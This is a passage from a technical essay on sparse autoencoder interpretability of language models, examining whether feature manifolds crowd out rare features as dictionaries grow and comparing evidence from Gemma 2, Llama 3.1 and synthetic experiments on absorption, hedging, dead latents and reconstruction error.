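A manifold's dimension matters as well as its intensity. With exact reconstruction, the removable part of a circle's penalty falls as 1/n², so β is 2, well above any plausible α. When such a circle replaces the manifold in the simulation, with λ = 0.1, it gets only about 9,000 of the 100 million latents. In general, n latents on a surface of intrinsic dimension m have a spacing proportional to n^(−1/m). The removable penalty is proportional to the square of the spacing, so β = 2/m. At α = 0.7, only surfaces of three or more dimensions could therefore crowd out rare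 features in the long run. This calculation is idealised. The slope of 0.05 measured on spheres is lower than 2/m, probably in part because it describes the whole loss, including a part that no number of latents can remove. Days and months are the standard examples of feature manifolds, but by this calculation they are poor candidates for absorbing millions of latents.

Dorrell gives a reason not to rely on the plateau for shells. With an ideal encoder, widening the dictionary splits its categories more finely until each ray of data has its own latent. Points on a shell that differ only in intensity lie on the same ray, so varying intensity wouldn't stop the splitting. The proof applies to dictionaries with more latents than half the square of the number of data points, a size no real dictionary approaches. Still, it suggests that the plateau comes from the simple encoders in use and not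 from the L1 objective. If so, a better encoder could make crowding out worse.

### If training misses the optimum

Both versions of the model assume perfect optimisation and unlimited data, and a real autoencoder has neither. Brill treats the data limit separately, so it is easy to estimate. A cluster that never appears in the training data can't be learned, so with T training examples the last learnable rank is about (αT)^(1/(1+α)). For the 40 billion tokens behind the GPT-4 dictionary and α = 0.5, that is about 7 million. Even a dictionary of 100 million latents trained on the same amount of data could find at most several million features of this kind, whether or not any of them were manifolds. The 3 million in the simulation is not far below this limit, so under these assumptions more training data might matter nearly as much as the absence of manifolds.

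Imperfect optimisation is harder to assess. Dorrell derived conditions that any locally optimal dictionary must satisfy, and found that real autoencoders satisfy them on their training data but increasingly violate them on more distant datasets. This is some evidence that training gets close to a local optimum. But a local optimum only rules out improvement by small changes, and moving a latent from a circle to an unrelated rare feature is a large change. Two dictionaries could both satisfy the conditions while dividing their latents very differently.

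If training stopped before reaching the finest tilings, manifolds would take up fewer latents than the model predicts. The freed latents wouldn't necessarily learn rare features, which provide a training signal only on the few inputs where they occur. They could equally die or duplicate other latents, in which case D(N) would stay low for a reason unrelated to geometry.

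## Whether dictionaries trained on language models behave this way

Manifolds crowd out rare features in the long run only if α exceeds β, meaning that features get rarer with rank faster than the loss on a manifold falls with extra latents. Researchers have only indirect estimates of these exponents for real language models. One test for tiling in trained dictionaries found little sign of it in Gemma 2 2B, and another found plenty in Llama 3.1 8B.

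### How quickly features become rare

Michaud and colleagues estimated α from Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of JumpReLU dictionaries for its Gemma 2 models. They ranked a dictionary's latents by how often they fire and plotted frequency against rank on logarithmic axes. Between the 100th and the 10,000th latent, the slope was −0.74 in a dictionary of 16,000 latents and −0.57 in one of 32,000. They concluded that if every latent matched one feature, α would be about 0.5 to 0.7.

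This step seems mistaken. In their model, the frequency of feature i is proportional to i^−(1+α). The plot shows each latent's own frequency, so its slope is −(1+α), not −α, and slopes of −0.74 and −0.57 give α = −0.26 and α = −0.43. The slope would be −α if the plot showed the summed frequency of all latents beyond a given rank, which falls as i^−α.

If the discrepancy stands, the firing frequencies favour the harmless regime, because β is positive and so exceeds any negative α. The table shows how much this matters by applying the allocation formulas to a dictionary of a million latents, with β = 0.05, the slope measured on higher-dimensional spheres.

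| Basis for α | α | Features found |
|---|---|---|
| Firing slopes, as Michaud and colleagues read them | 0.5 to 0.7 | 7,500 to 3,100 |
| Firing slopes, using their formula | −0.43 to −0.26 | 460,000 to 300,000 |
| Language model scaling, lower figure | 0.07 | 75,000 |
| Language model scaling, higher figure | 0.34 | 17,000 |

The last two rows come from a second estimate, which Michaud and colleagues call highly speculative. It assumes that a language model learns its features in order of frequency as it gets larger, so the rate at which its prediction loss falls with size reflects how quickly features become rare. Kaplan and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.07 for this rate in 2020, and Hoffmann and colleagues measured 0.34 in 2022. Both exceed 0.05, so both imply crowding out at that β, though 0.07 is only just above the threshold. The estimate also assumes that the pieces a model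 learns one at a time as it grows are the same kind of thing as the features in one layer's activations.

There are also reasons not to take the negative values of α literally. If latents matched features one to one, the same common features would appear in the same order in both Gemma Scope dictionaries, and the slopes would be equal. The slopes differ, so either the dictionaries have different sparsity levels or their latents don't match features one to one. The slopes also cover only ranks 100 to 10,000, but the behaviour of a very large dictionary depends on features ranked much lower.

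Michaud and colleagues point out that tiling would distort the plot, as would absorption and latents for combinations of features. The effect of tiling is easy to calculate if we assume that each feature's latents divide its values equally and fire one at a time. At α = 0.7 and β = 0.05, common features would then have so many latents that each one fires hardly more often than a latent for a rare feature. In a dictionary of 10,000 latents, the most common latent would fire only about 1.5 times as often as the rarest. In the Gemma Scope dictionary of 16,000 latents, the 100th latent fires about 30 times as often as the 10,000th.

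This simplest version of crowding out therefore doesn't fit the data. A more realistic version might, because some values of a feature are more common than others. Texts mention 1999 far more often than 1903, for example, and tiles that fire at unequal rates could produce almost any slope. Firing frequencies alone probably can't determine α.

### What reconstruction error adds

Another estimate comes from how quickly error falls as dictionaries grow. In the allocation model, the total loss falls as N^(−min(α, β)), so a measured loss curve should give the smaller of α and β.

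In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) fitted such curves to 844 Gemma Scope dictionaries, covering all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They compared dictionaries of different widths at the same sparsity level, usually 50 active latents. At the three layers of the 2B model with the widest choice of dictionary sizes, the exponent ranged from 0.12 to 0.23. It rose to between 0.38 and 0.40 when they allowed for a floor, meaning error that remains however many latents are added. For comparison, they cite Gao and colleagues' exponents of 0.181 for GPT-4, about 0.26 for GPT-2 small and 0.04 for pure Gaussian noise.

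If the allocation model applies, α and β are both at least about 0.12 in Gemma 2 2B. A β of 0.05 would then be too low, and so would the α of 0.07 from language model scaling. (The sphere slope of 0.05 came from a fit without a floor, so it is fairer to compare it with 0.12 to 0.23.) But we can't tell from this measurement which exponent is smaller. If β is smaller and α is 0.7, 100 times more latents would recover only about 21 to 44 times more features. If α is smaller, the number of features recovered grows in proportion to the number of latents.

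A negative α is harder to reconcile with these curves. It would require the list of features to be finite, since otherwise the average number of features present on an input would grow without limit. As a dictionary approached the end of the list, its error would fall ever faster on logarithmic axes. The fitted curves instead flatten gradually, but the largest Gemma Scope dictionaries had less training relative to their size, which would also flatten the curve. The comparison is also loose because Zaher and colleagues measured reconstruction error at a fixed sparsity level, while the loss in the allocation model includes a sparsity penalty.

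The study mainly aimed to explain why the exponent differs between layers. Zaher and colleagues estimated the curvature and intrinsic dimension of each layer's activations. In the 9B model, curvature alone predicted 87 percent of the variation in the exponent when they left out each layer in turn. They also trained TopK dictionaries on 150 artificial manifolds with 4 to 16 intrinsic dimensions. Among manifolds with at least 7 intrinsic dimensions, intrinsic dimension explained 82 percent of the variation in how fast error fell, and curvature explained only 9 percent. Curvature mattered more for the error remaining at the largest width.

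The results for artificial manifolds support one premise of the crowding-out argument, that higher-dimensional manifolds improve more slowly as latents are added. The results for Gemma are more ambiguous, because the "manifold" there is the cloud of all activations at a layer, not the values of one feature. Such a cloud can have many dimensions without any feature manifolds. If 20 single-direction features are present and vary independently in strength, nearby activations fill 20 dimensions, which is within the estimated intrinsic dimension of about 15 to 26 at the layers with the widest choice of dictionaries. The cloud can also look curved, because a larger neighbourhood includes activations with different features present, which lie in different flat pieces.

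### Latents that point in nearly the same direction

A more direct approach is to look for cases where many latents cover one small curve. Neighbouring latents on such a curve must point in similar directions, as the 24 latents on a circle did. Michaud and colleagues therefore found each latent's nearest neighbour by cosine similarity in Gemma Scope dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

The similarities were well above the roughly 0.1 expected for the nearest of 262,000 random directions in 2,304 dimensions. But few latents had a near-duplicate. Some dictionaries had a small group of 10 to 100 latents whose similarity to their nearest neighbour exceeded 0.97. If latents were spaced evenly around a circle, it would take at least 26 of them to exceed that similarity.

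Michaud and colleagues examined this group in a dictionary of 262,000 latents with an average of 121 active. In every case the nearest neighbour was dead (it hadn't fired in more than 250 million tokens), so the pairs couldn't be dividing a manifold between them. Many of the live latents fired on single digits or single letters. The researchers had no explanation, but wondered whether the latents had started to tile a manifold during training, and one of each pair had died when the two came too close.

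Inception v1, an older image classifier, showed more duplication. In a ReLU autoencoder with 7,680 latents, a meaningful fraction had a very similar neighbour. These neighbours could be tiles, but they could also be copies, which the L1 penalty barely discourages because two identical latents at strength 1 incur the same L1 penalty as one at strength 2. We can't tell which they are without checking whether they fire on different inputs.

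For Gemma, the result is fairly good evidence against very fine tiling of circles and other simple curves. It is much weaker evidence against fine tiling of higher-dimensional manifolds, which are the ones that might absorb millions of latents. On the surface of a ball in eight dimensions, 10,000 well-spread latents would still be about 30 degrees apart, a similarity of 0.87. By the same rough packing estimate, the surface could hold a few million latents before the similarity between neighbours had to exceed 0.97. A dictionary could therefore devote most of its latents to such a surface and still have few near-duplicates.

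Another problem, raised by Bhalla and colleagues, is that latents covering adjacent parts of a manifold need not have similar directions. They took three latents each for colours, days and temperature from dictionaries trained on Llama 3.1 8B, and tested which similarity measures could sort the nine back into their three groups. Cosine similarity between directions failed. The clearest grouping came from how often latents fire together, and from a statistical model of which latents make each other more or less likely to fire, after accounting for the rest. Nine latents are a small sample, but the test shows that latents for one manifold can be hard to recognise from their directions.

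### Manifolds in Llama 3.1 8B

Bhalla and colleagues started from known manifolds and asked how dictionaries represent them. They trained 25 autoencoders on 500 million tokens of 4,096-dimensional activations from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. The dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 latents, which is 8 or 16 per dimension. Most had a target of 64, 128 or 256 active latents, but the ReLU autoencoders used different L1 weights instead.

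The set included ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK autoencoders and two variants of TopK. BatchTopK keeps the largest values across a whole batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more latents than others. Matryoshka autoencoders arrange their latents in nested groups of increasing size. For the main analysis, Bhalla and colleagues used only the 16 dictionaries that explained more than 85 percent of the variance in activations.

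Bhalla and colleagues then measured subspace capture as in their synthetic benchmark, plotting variance explained against the number of latents in the group. They tested colours, years and the other manifolds described earlier, as well as less obvious ones such as the formality of a sentence. If a dictionary had captured a manifold compactly, the curve would level off once the group was about as large as the manifold's ambient dimension. Averaged over manifolds and dictionaries, the curve levelled off well beyond that point. They conclude that current autoencoders dilute manifolds.

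For each dictionary, the researchers also plotted the activity of the ten most relevant latents against the year in the prompt. Plots of activity against a feature's value are called tuning curves, and neuroscientists use them for brain cells that respond to a particular place or the angle of an edge. Many of the latents responded smoothly over a limited range of years, and neighbouring ranges overlapped. Others were the last-digit latents mentioned earlier.

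The last-digit latents may simply detect digit tokens, with no special connection to years. Llama 3.1 splits long numbers into tokens of up to three digits, so "1987" becomes "198" and "7". The researchers recorded activations at the last token, which for these prompts is the final digit. A latent that fires on every tenth year could therefore be a detector for the token "7".

Bhalla and colleagues mapped which latent was strongest at points around the days-of-the-week manifold. They sampled the points in the three dimensions where the activations varied most and passed each one through a dictionary. Different latents dominated the regions around different days. As they expected, TopK encoders divided the space by angle and ReLU encoders divided it with flat boundaries.

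In Goodfire's example from the temperature manifold, a latent labelled "Cold weather and its effects" fires at one end, and one labelled "Extreme heat and its effects on activities and environments" fires at the other. These latents cover different parts of the manifold, but "cold weather" is also a sensible feature in its own right, which a language model might represent even if it had no continuous scale of temperature. Whether we count the two latents as one feature or two depends on the earlier question about manifolds and bundles of correlated directions.

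The sparsity level may also have contributed to the dilution. In the synthetic benchmark, dilution appeared when TopK kept more latents active than the manifolds needed, and the Llama dictionaries with a set target for active latents had at least 64 active. Because the published capture curve is an average, it doesn't show whether dictionaries with fewer active latents did better.

### How many latents the manifolds use

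The results for Gemma and Llama are compatible. Near-duplicate latents would indicate a fine tiling of a simple curve, while dilution only requires more latents than the manifold's ambient dimension. Seven latents for the days of the week would exceed the two dimensions of a plane, but if they were evenly spaced on a circle, neighbours would be 51 degrees apart, with a cosine similarity of only 0.62.

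For rare features, the size of the excess matters more than its existence. Bhalla and colleagues describe a diluted manifold as often using about ten times as many latents as its ambient dimension, so a manifold with an ambient dimension of three would use about 30. Nine such manifolds would use 270 latents, less than 1 percent of a dictionary of 32,768, and it would take more than 500 manifolds to use half the dictionary. A language model might well have 500 manifolds, since texts are full of quantities, dates, places and degrees, but nobody has counted them.

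A dictionary is in the pathological regime only if the number of latents per manifold keeps growing as the dictionary grows. Even 500 diluted manifolds wouldn't meet that condition if each one stopped at 30 latents. The Llama results can't show whether the number keeps growing, because the capture curve combines both dictionary sizes.

Comparing the two sizes separately would be difficult anyway, because the larger dictionaries probably hadn't finished training. A well-trained larger dictionary should explain at least as much variance as a smaller one. But in all three cases where TopK or BatchTopK dictionaries had the same number of active latents, doubling the width slightly reduced the variance explained. For TopK with 128 active latents, it fell from 86.1 to 84.8 percent.

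Counting latents per manifold also overstates how many the manifold takes from other features if some of those latents help represent other features too, as the last-digit ones might. The relevant number is how many latents would become available if the manifold weren't there. Neither study measured this or checked which rare features the dictionaries had missed.

### Tracking manifolds and rare features as dictionaries grow

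The most direct test of the argument would be to train dictionaries of increasing size on the same model and track both the share of latents used for known manifolds and the number of rare features found. The allocation formulas predict quite different results. The table shows the expected growth when a dictionary becomes 64 times larger, for example from 16,000 latents to about a million, with α = 0.7.

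| Loss on each feature as it gets more latents | Latents on the most common manifold | Features found |
|---|---|---|
| Falls slowly (β = 0.05) | 64 times as many | 13 times as many |
| Falls quickly (β = 2) | 11 times as many | 64 times as many |
| Levels off early | No change | 64 times as many |

Researchers could choose a few hundred concepts of known frequency, from everyday ones to obscure place names and programming libraries, instead of counting every feature. They could then find the frequency below which a dictionary has no latent for them. As the dictionary grew, that cutoff would fall by a factor of about 79 in the first row of the table and almost 1,200 in the second. The concepts should come from outside the dictionaries, and a separate probe should confirm that the language model represents them. Otherwise, a latent might be missing only because the model lacks the feature.

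A slowly moving cutoff would point to manifolds only if the number of latents on them also grew, because poor training or duplicate latents could slow the cutoff too. To test causation, researchers could also erase some known manifolds from the activations and train a second dictionary of the same size on what remains. If the manifolds had been crowding out rare features, the second dictionary should find more of those features. Researchers could erase the same number of randomly chosen dimensions as a control, since any erasure also removes parts of other features.

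Recent work covers parts of this experiment. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) predicts that larger dictionaries recover more of the basic features, or atoms, starting with the most common. That would be the harmless outcome if each addition were a new feature. The theory also predicts that a broad feature that splits in a larger dictionary should reappear in a still larger one if the sparsity level is suitable. Manifolds would be a hard case for the theory, because a finer tiling puts latents in new positions instead of keeping the old ones and adding more.

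*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) counts features as dictionaries grow, but in toy networks with 64 hidden neurons. The networks learned three tasks, each requiring them to decide whether four bits contain an odd number of ones, so the number of meaningful features was limited. The dictionaries had between half and 16 times as many latents as the network had neurons. When the L1 sparsity penalty had a weight of 0.1 or more, the feature count levelled off as the dictionary grew, though a weight of 10 suppressed features altogether. With a weight of 0.01, the count kept growing, which the paper attributes to dictionaries splitting single features into ever finer parts. These tasks involve no manifolds, but the result shows that the number of features found can depend heavily on the sparsity penalty. An experiment on a language model would therefore need to repeat its measurements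 at several penalty weights.

A first test wouldn't require training new dictionaries, because Gemma Scope already offers up to seven sizes for three layers of each of the two Gemma 2 models, the largest with about a million latents. A low count of rare features would be inconclusive, because the largest dictionaries were trained unevenly and the missing features might be undertrained rather than crowded out. The number of latents on known manifolds would be more informative. If it barely changed between dictionaries of 16,000 and a million latents, those manifolds couldn't be keeping rare features out.

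## How features are missed even when every feature is a single direction

A dictionary can miss nearly all the features even when the data contain no manifolds. Korznikov and colleagues showed this with artificial activations, each built from about 20 of 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with strengths near 1. They trained dictionaries with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active, so both the dictionary size and the sparsity level were correct. A direction counts as recovered here if its cosine similarity with some latent exceeds 0.8.

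Four architectures were compared, first with all directions equally common and then with directions that ranged in frequency from about one input in 16 to one in 300,000.

| Architecture | Recovered, equal frequencies | Recovered, unequal frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 3 of 3,200 | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

With equal frequencies, the three failing architectures still explained about 67 percent of the variance in the activations. With unequal frequencies, all four explained about 71 percent. Someone who judged these dictionaries by reconstruction alone would not notice that most features were missing.

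A low discovery count is therefore not evidence of manifolds. The features in this test occur independently of one another, so co-occurrence cannot explain the misses. TopK found almost every direction when frequencies were equal, so the data must have been enough to identify them, and the other three architectures failed because of their training objective or the path training took. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its fixed limit on active latents for every input, which allows fewer alternative solutions than a softer constraint.

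The failure with unequal frequencies is easier to understand. All four architectures mainly recovered the most common directions. With these frequencies, the most common 8 percent of directions account for about 55 percent of all occurrences, and the most common 43 percent account for nearly 99 percent, so recovering the rest would barely lower the loss.

Interference is probably worse in the control than in a language model. With 20 features present in 100 dimensions, the typical interference on a reading is √(20/100), or 0.45, compared with the earlier rough estimate of 0.19 for Gemma 2 2B. On each input, roughly 40 absent features would give readings at least as strong as that of a typical present one. The lower interference in a language model should make recovery easier, although Korznikov and colleagues argue that a more realistic setting could only be harder, because real features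 are correlated. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) extends the test to 768 dimensions and varies both the number of true directions, from 3,072 to 12,288, and how unequally they fire.

TopK's advantage may not carry over to language models. On Gemma 2 2B, TopK dictionaries did only a little better than versions with partly frozen random weights, and Korznikov and colleagues call TopK's success on synthetic data an artifact of the simple setup. The ranking of architectures also varies between synthetic experiments. *SynthSAEBench* adds correlations and a hierarchy to its single-direction features, and in its own experiments Matryoshka dictionaries matched the true features best, ahead of BatchTopK and JumpReLU. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their four architectures on the same benchmark with a different similarity score, TopK came first and Matryoshka last. The control shows that a huge gap is possible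 without manifolds, but we can't apply its percentages to a real dictionary.

### Splitting and absorption

Features in text do occur together, which causes further failures that the control excludes. In feature splitting, several latents divide up one broad feature. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports two latents for the letter L in a Gemma Scope dictionary of 16,000 latents, one that fires on tokens starting with a lowercase l and one that fires on those starting with an uppercase L. A probe for the letter became noticeably more accurate when it could use both latents. Splitting was more common in dictionaries with fewer active latents.

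Splitting can use more latents than there are features. Suppose each of the 26 letters has its own direction, and so do uppercase and lowercase. Those 28 directions are enough to describe the first character of any word. A dictionary that splits every letter by case has 52 latents, but it needs only one latent to fire on each word instead of two.

Absorption is a less regular kind of splitting, in which a broad latent fails to fire on some inputs that contain its feature. Chanin and colleagues reproduced it with four perpendicular features of strength 1 and four latents. When the features occurred independently, the dictionary learned one latent for each. They then changed the data so that feature 1 occurred only together with feature 0, just as the word "short" always has the property "starts with S". Latent 1 then pointed along the sum of the two features and fired whenever feature 1 was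 present. Latent 0 still pointed along feature 0, but it no longer fired when feature 1 was present.

The sparsity penalty causes this, because activating one latent along the sum of two features incurs a smaller penalty than activating two separate latents, as in the earlier example of French legal text. Feature 0 was present on 25 percent of inputs and feature 1 on 5 percent, so latent 0 missed a fifth of feature 0's occurrences. How many features this dictionary has recovered depends on the test. Each of the four features has its own latent, but latent 1 lies 45 degrees from feature 1, a cosine similarity of 0.71, so only three would pass the 0.8 threshold.

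The example of "short" comes from layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, where a latent for "starts with S" fires on most such tokens, but a latent for the word "short" fires on that one instead. The "short" latent's direction is only about a fifth as similar to a probe for the letter S as the main latent's is, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of the S direction. Switching off the "short" latent strongly affected the model's ability to give the first letter. The effect was no longer significant once Chanin and colleagues had removed the S component from the latent's direction.

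*A Is for Absorption* (2024) found absorption in every dictionary it tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries. Its metric counts only cases in which a feature's main latents don't activate and a single other latent clearly represents the feature instead, so it probably misses some absorption. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of benchmarks for sparse autoencoders, extends the metric to partial absorption and to cases where several latents together replace the main ones.

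### Hedging and combination latents

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) found that a dictionary with fewer latents than there are features merges parts of correlated features, and that this hedging gets worse as the dictionary gets narrower. Hedging results from the reconstruction error, not from the sparsity penalty that causes absorption.

Suppose a dictionary has a latent for "French" but none for "legal", and half of all French texts are legal. Both features have strength 1, and their directions are perpendicular. If the latent points exactly along "French", the average squared error on French texts is 0.5, because the legal part is missing from half of them. If the latent reconstructs "French" plus half of "legal", the squared error is 0.25 on every French text. Training therefore tilts the latent 27 degrees towards "legal", so the latent wrongly adds some of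 the "legal" feature when it reconstructs a French recipe.

The tilted latent's similarity with "French" is 0.89, which still passes the 0.8 threshold. With three such companion features instead of one, the similarity falls to 0.76, and the test would count "French" as missing. *Feature Hedging* argues that language model dictionaries almost certainly meet both conditions, because they have fewer latents than the model has features and many of those features are correlated.

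The sparsity penalty instead produces latents for combinations of features, like the one for French legal text. Bart Bussmann and colleagues looked for such latents by training a second sparse autoencoder on the directions of the first. *A is for Absorption* reports that this split a latent for "Einstein" into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

If the language model has no separate Einstein feature, that latent uses up a place in the dictionary without adding to D(N). But the decomposition doesn't prove that the model lacks one. The model presumably represents facts about Einstein that don't follow from his being a German physicist, and it might store them along a direction that also overlaps with the parts in the decomposition.

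### Dead latents

Latents that never fire are the easiest part of the gap to measure. About 65 percent of the latents in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary never fired, so the GPT-4 dictionary, though half the size, had more live latents, about 15 million.

Gao and colleagues found that up to 90 percent of latents died without countermeasures. The two most effective countermeasures were starting each latent's encoder weights equal to its decoder direction and adding a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the live ones. The smaller dictionaries that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 2B had only about 0.1 percent dead latents. Dead latents therefore account for much of the gap in one well-known dictionary and almost none of it in others.

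The count of dead latents is less reliable for very rare features. If a feature occurs on average once in 20 million tokens, a working latent for it has about a 61 percent chance of not activating over 10 million tokens and being counted as dead.

A latent can also be alive but poorly trained. For autoencoders trained on GPT-4's activations, the number of tokens needed to finish training grew roughly as N^0.65, where N is the number of latents, so doubling the number of latents took only about 57 percent more tokens. Gao and colleagues point out that this trend can't continue indefinitely, because the training data per latent would approach zero.

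### A badly chosen sparsity level

*Sparse but Wrong* (2025) tested dictionaries on artificial data with 11 features present on average. With 11 active latents, the dictionary learned the true features exactly. With 5, it mixed correlated features together, which affected every latent, especially those for common features. With 18, some latents mixed features, but many were still correct.

Allowing too few active latents has an effect similar to hedging, which happens when the dictionary has too few latents in total. Even a small shortfall can distort the learned directions. In a smaller example with two features present on average, a dictionary averaging 1.8 active latents learned directions that mixed features. Each latent included a little of the features that tend to occur with its own feature, or a negative amount of those that tend to be absent when it is present.

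This could explain a pattern in the SynthSAEBench scores that Korznikov and colleagues report. The benchmark has 34 features present on average. With 20 active latents, the average similarity between true and learned directions was between 0.31 and 0.64, depending on the architecture. With 100, all four architectures scored higher, between 0.38 and 0.83. Having too many active latents may therefore harm recovery less than having too few.

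Nobody knows the right sparsity level for a language model, and it may differ between layers. In *A is for Absorption*, the latents for first letters were cleanest with about 25 to 50 active latents in the first half of Gemma 2 2B and about 50 to 100 in the second half. Sparsity also affects manifolds. Bhalla and colleagues found shattering when few latents were active and dilution when many were. If a dictionary uses many latents for one feature, the sparsity level may be a cause, whether or not the feature is a manifold.

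### Dark matter and the error floor

Missing features should also contribute to reconstruction error, the part of activations that dictionaries fail to reconstruct, which researchers call dark matter. Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn of Anthropic proposed that it may consist of a very large number of rare features that current dictionaries haven't learned. If so, the error should keep falling towards zero as dictionaries grow.

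Gao and colleagues instead found that the error fits a curve with a floor. For GPT-4, they fitted this formula to the error of a dictionary with N latents, k of them active, as a share of the total variance:

error = e^(−0.50) · k^0.26 · N^(−0.017 − 0.042·ln k) + e^(−1.32) · k^(−0.085)

Only the first term depends on N. With 16 million latents and k = 128, the first term is about 0.05 and the floor is about 0.18. So if the formula holds for much larger dictionaries, they would still leave about 18 percent of the variance unexplained. Allowing more active latents doesn't help much, because quadrupling k lowers the floor by only 11 percent.

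Gao and colleagues hadn't expected a floor, and they suggest that unstructured noise in the activations might explain it. But the fitted floor could be a very slow decline in the error. If part of the error fell as N^(−0.02), a dictionary 1,000 times larger would reduce that part by only 13 percent. Extremely rare features could produce such a decline, so the floor doesn't refute the proposal by Olah and Jermyn.

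In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) examined the reconstruction error of dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each dictionary, they found the linear map that best predicts the error vector from the original activation. They call the part this map predicts linear error and the rest nonlinear error. About half of the error was linear, although the share ranged from 15 to 72 percent between dictionaries. The size of the error was even more predictable, with a linear probe explaining 70 to 95 percent of its variation.

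Missing features can produce linear error. If a missing feature is perpendicular to all the others, projecting the activation onto its direction gives exactly the missing part. Linear error should therefore shrink as a dictionary learns more features, and Engels and colleagues found that it did. In the middle layers they studied, nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew at a fixed sparsity level. It fell slightly in some other layers.

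"Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders" concludes that nonlinear error contains fewer features that a larger dictionary could still learn. It tests this by training a new dictionary on each part of the error from a Gemma 2 9B dictionary. The one trained on nonlinear error left 59 percent of the variance unexplained, against 54 percent for linear error, and its latents scored about 5 percentage points lower on interpretability. Both differences are in the expected direction but small. A more powerful encoder reduced the total error by 3 to 5 percent and left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. Adding nonlinear error back to the reconstruction improved the language model's predictions about as much as its size would suggest, so it isn't irrelevant noise.

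Linear error corresponds only roughly to rare directions, and nonlinear error to curved features. A manifold with no latents produces linear error because a linear map can project onto the space that contains it. Single-direction features can also produce nonlinear error when they overlap.

If the reconstruction error makes up a share s of the activation's variance, has no preferred direction and is uncorrelated with the reconstruction, then the best linear prediction of the error is s times the activation. That prediction has s² of the activation's variance, so it accounts for a fraction s²/s = s of the error's variance. In the equal-frequency control by Korznikov and colleagues, the random directions make these conditions plausible, and s is about 0.33 for the failing architectures. A linear prediction would therefore miss about two thirds of their error, which would count as nonlinear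 even though every feature in the data is a single direction. Running the decomposition on those dictionaries would test this.

The same formula applies to the circle tiled with four latents, where only the nearest latent fires. The error there was 18 percent of the variance, so only 18 percent of that error is linear.

The fact that nonlinear error stays constant as dictionaries grow is therefore more informative than its existence. The error would be expected to fall if larger dictionaries were tiling simple curves more finely or learning the overlapping rare features that caused it. A constant level could come from noise, from features too rare for any existing dictionary to have learned, or from higher-dimensional manifolds. At β = 0.05, giving a manifold 64 times as many latents reduces its loss by only 19 percent, which would be hard to distinguish from no change.

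In 2026, Zaher and colleagues found a link between curvature and the error left at the largest width, which suggests that curved structure contributes to the error floor. But the control by Korznikov and colleagues, also from 2026, left about 30 percent of the variance unexplained with no curvature and no added noise. Better reconstruction doesn't necessarily mean that a dictionary has found more features. *SynthSAEBench* found that autoencoders based on matching pursuit reduced their error by exploiting the overlap between directions, without learning the true features.

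### How the mechanisms differ as dictionaries grow

If a dictionary tiles a manifold, a larger dictionary should have more live latents on that manifold, each firing on a narrower range of values and pointing in nearly the same direction as its neighbours. The table compares this pattern with the trends for the other mechanisms. Experiments support the trends for absorption, hedging and dead latents, and the rest are inferences from how each mechanism works.

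| Mechanism | Expected change as N grows | Difference from tiling |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | More latents per broad feature, until every subcategory has one | Subcategories are distinct, with no values in between |
| Absorption | Broad latents acquire more exceptions | The exceptions match specific features such as single words |
| Hedging | Less mixing, as more features get their own latents | The problem shrinks instead of growing |
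| Combination latents | More pairs and larger groups | A latent fires only when all its component features are present |
| Dead latents | A larger share, unless training prevents it | The surplus latents never fire |
| Sparsity level too low | Mixed latents remain, and new latents may represent more combinations | Raising L0 at the same N reduces the problem |

Combination latents are the hardest to tell from tiling by direction alone. If the months lie on a circle, the directions for January and March add up to the direction for February, so a second autoencoder could break down a February latent just as it broke down "Einstein". The texts on which a latent fires distinguish the two cases better. A latent for French legal text fires only on texts that are both French and legal, while a latent for February fires on texts that mention neither January nor March.

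Several mechanisms can operate in the same dictionary, and a change in one can partly offset a change in another. For example, a larger dictionary might have less hedging but more absorption, so its recovery score could stay the same even though it misses features for different reasons.

### When splitting is tiling under another name

The uppercase and lowercase latents for L are a clear example of splitting without a manifold, because no letter is halfway between uppercase and lowercase. For temperatures, where "cool" lies between "cold" and "mild", the same growth in the number of latents could count as tiling. Most broad features are harder to classify as one or the other.

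Counting the dimensions that a group of latents spans helps distinguish a split feature from a circular one. Suppose a dictionary splits "dog" into 24 breeds, and each latent points along the sum of a shared dog direction and its own breed direction, where all these directions are perpendicular and equally long. The latents span 24 dimensions, and any two have a cosine similarity of 0.5, however many breeds there are. If we subtract their average, they become almost perpendicular. By contrast, 24 latents evenly spaced around a circle span only two dimensions. Neighbours have a cosine similarity of 0.97, and subtracting the average doesn't change this because the average is zero.

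The test becomes unreliable if the model compresses related features into a small space. In the calculation for twelve correlated months, the best compression into three dimensions put the months on a circle. The latents that split "month" into January, February and so on are then the same latents that tile the circle. Whether we call this splitting or tiling matters only when we count features or ask how the model treats values between months.

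Crowding out can happen without a manifold, since it requires only that the loss on a broad feature keeps falling slowly as it gets more latents. A long list of subcategories can have this effect. Suppose the frequency of the jth most common dog breed is proportional to j^−(1+a). Once n breeds have latents, the loss that further latents could remove is roughly proportional to n^−a. If a is small, "dog" could take thousands of latents before a rare programming library gets one. Those latents count as thousands of discovered features if each breed is a feature, in which case D(N) keeps pace with N, but as only one if "dog" is a single feature with many values.

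## The evidence for stable single-direction features

A thousand latents for dog breeds could count as a thousand discoveries or as one, depending on whether the model has a definite set of features. Two papers from 2025 suggest that sparse autoencoders, at least, don't converge on such a set.

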